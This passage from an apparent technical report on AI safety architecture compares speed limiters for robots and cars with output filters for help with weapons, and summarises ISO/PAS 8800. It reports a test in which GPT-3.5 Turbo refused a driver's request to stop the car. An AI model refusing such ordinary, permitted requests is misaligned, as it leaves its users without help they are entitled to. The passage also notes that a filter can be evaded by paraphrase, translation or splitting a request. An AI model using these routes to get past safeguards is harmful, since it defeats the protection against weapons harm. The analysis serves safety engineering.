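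A mobile robot has no such entrance. Its manufacturer could always keep it below 0.25 metres per second, but this would make it much less useful. Adler and Klaes note that limiting its speed only near people preserves performance but introduces assumptions about the sensor. An infrared camera, for example, must detect a worker's body heat through clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. If the limiter uses a neural network to recognise people, it is no longer a simple checker.

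This is why the lane-keeping design does not carry over to Level 3. A limit on steering or braking force cannot detect a vehicle blocking the lane, and the driver may not be watching, so the checker needs to perceive the road too. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a second, independent perception path, which need not use AI, but notes that the car must then determine which path is right when they disagree. A factory robot can stop whenever its two paths disagree, if stopping is safe.

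A limiter that halts the robot for every shadow will make the robot useless, and staff may look for ways to switch the limiter off. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if the gripper is pressing on someone's hand.

A limiter also cannot supply a command that the model fails to give. In one test by Feakins and colleagues, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. Refusing is the safe response to a question about weapons, but a moving car needs a way to brake that is separate from the model.

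The other weakness is that a limiter controls only the hazards that somebody has specified. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 addresses bad road surfaces only if the system description includes a requirement to handle them. A speed limit will not stop a laboratory robot from slowly pouring the wrong chemical. Engineers could add a limit for this if they thought of it and had a way to identify the chemical.

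These remaining hazards can be serious even if the model is rated QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that is meant to offer hands-off driving only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, so the car makes the offer there. The three ratings (S2, E2 and C2) add up to 6, which gives QM, but the driver could still accept the offer and crash. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore want a full analysis under ISO 21448 even for AI components rated QM. The robot's manufacturer would need a similar analysis of what the model can do while staying below the speed limit.

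### Why text has no equivalent of a speed limit

A speed limiter compares one number with another. To limit help with weapons in the same way, a conventional program would need to measure a property that all usable help has and harmless text mostly lacks, and no such property is known.

A list of forbidden words would catch some answers, but the model could give the same instructions in a paraphrase, another language or a code. It could also spread them over several conversations, none of them dangerous alone. The list would also block medical textbooks. Whether an answer is "usable" depends partly on what the reader already knows, which the filter cannot measure. A virologist may easily fill in a missing step that would stop a beginner.

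The developer could make the filter block everything related to biology. That would prevent more harm, but the system would lose most of its value for doctors and students, and a determined user might still disguise the subject. Only a filter that blocked every answer would be certain to meet the requirement. A filter that judges meaning would have to be another learned model, so the developer would be back to the arrangement with two models.

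Simple limits can work on actions connected with the hazard. For example, a permissions system could stop an agent from ordering DNA or operating laboratory equipment, because a conventional program can recognise those commands. But it could not stop a person from reading the model's instructions and placing the order themselves.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. It applies whether the AI performs a function or serves as a safety mechanism. Because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly, it does not set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, and each project has to make its own safety argument.

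According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, developers must choose sufficient measures, in the architecture or the development process, to make the AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from the components' errors. They must argue that the chosen combination is effective. They must also analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its architectural elements.

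*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy among the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. ISO adapts the document's redundancy patterns from ISO/IEC's more general report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment controlled by AI. One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with identifying software units within neural networks. This annex and the one on architectural measures are informative, meaning they give guidance and set no requirements.

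None of this makes it easier to give a model a lower ASIL. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its development methods by integrity level, so a developer cannot look up which methods a model at ASIL B may omit. The simple limiter stays under ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models, while ISO 26262 still covers non-AI elements.

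The document also gives little help with models like those in the analysis. It covers how AI running outside a car affects the car, but not how that AI is developed, so it would exclude the development of a frontier model in a data centre. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system's behaviour fits human values and intentions. The suggested measures include adversarial testing, written instructions about values, and training on human feedback. These may make a model refuse more reliably, but they do not add a second element that could meet the requirement if the model failed. ISO has marked the document for revision.

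### Evidence that would change the negative answers

| Failed combination | Evidence that could change the result |
|---|---|
| One network, robot speed | Each part keeps the robot within the limit when the other fails, and researchers can corrupt any shared layer without defeating both. The slowing part would probably need its own sensor input and layers |
| One network, weapon help | After deletion, the model gives no usable help even with a search tool and further training. With the knowledge still in place, the refusals withstand determined attacks. Separate teams decide what to delete and what to refuse |
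| Two models, robot speed | Each model meets the required failure rate and response time alone. Experiments that vary the conditions find no important shared cause, using different sensors and training data |
| Two models, weapon help | Each model stops determined attackers alone, and attackers who know about both cannot find requests that defeat them together. The models have different origins, and independent evaluators use their own definitions of dangerous help |
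| Model and limiter, weapon help | Researchers find a measurable property of usable help that survives paraphrase, translation and division into small pieces |

The result for two models and robot speed is probably the easiest to change, because engineers can measure a robot's speed and repeat an experiment thousands of times. For help with building a weapon, evaluators would first have to agree on which answers count as usable, and they could not safely test that by letting people try to build one.
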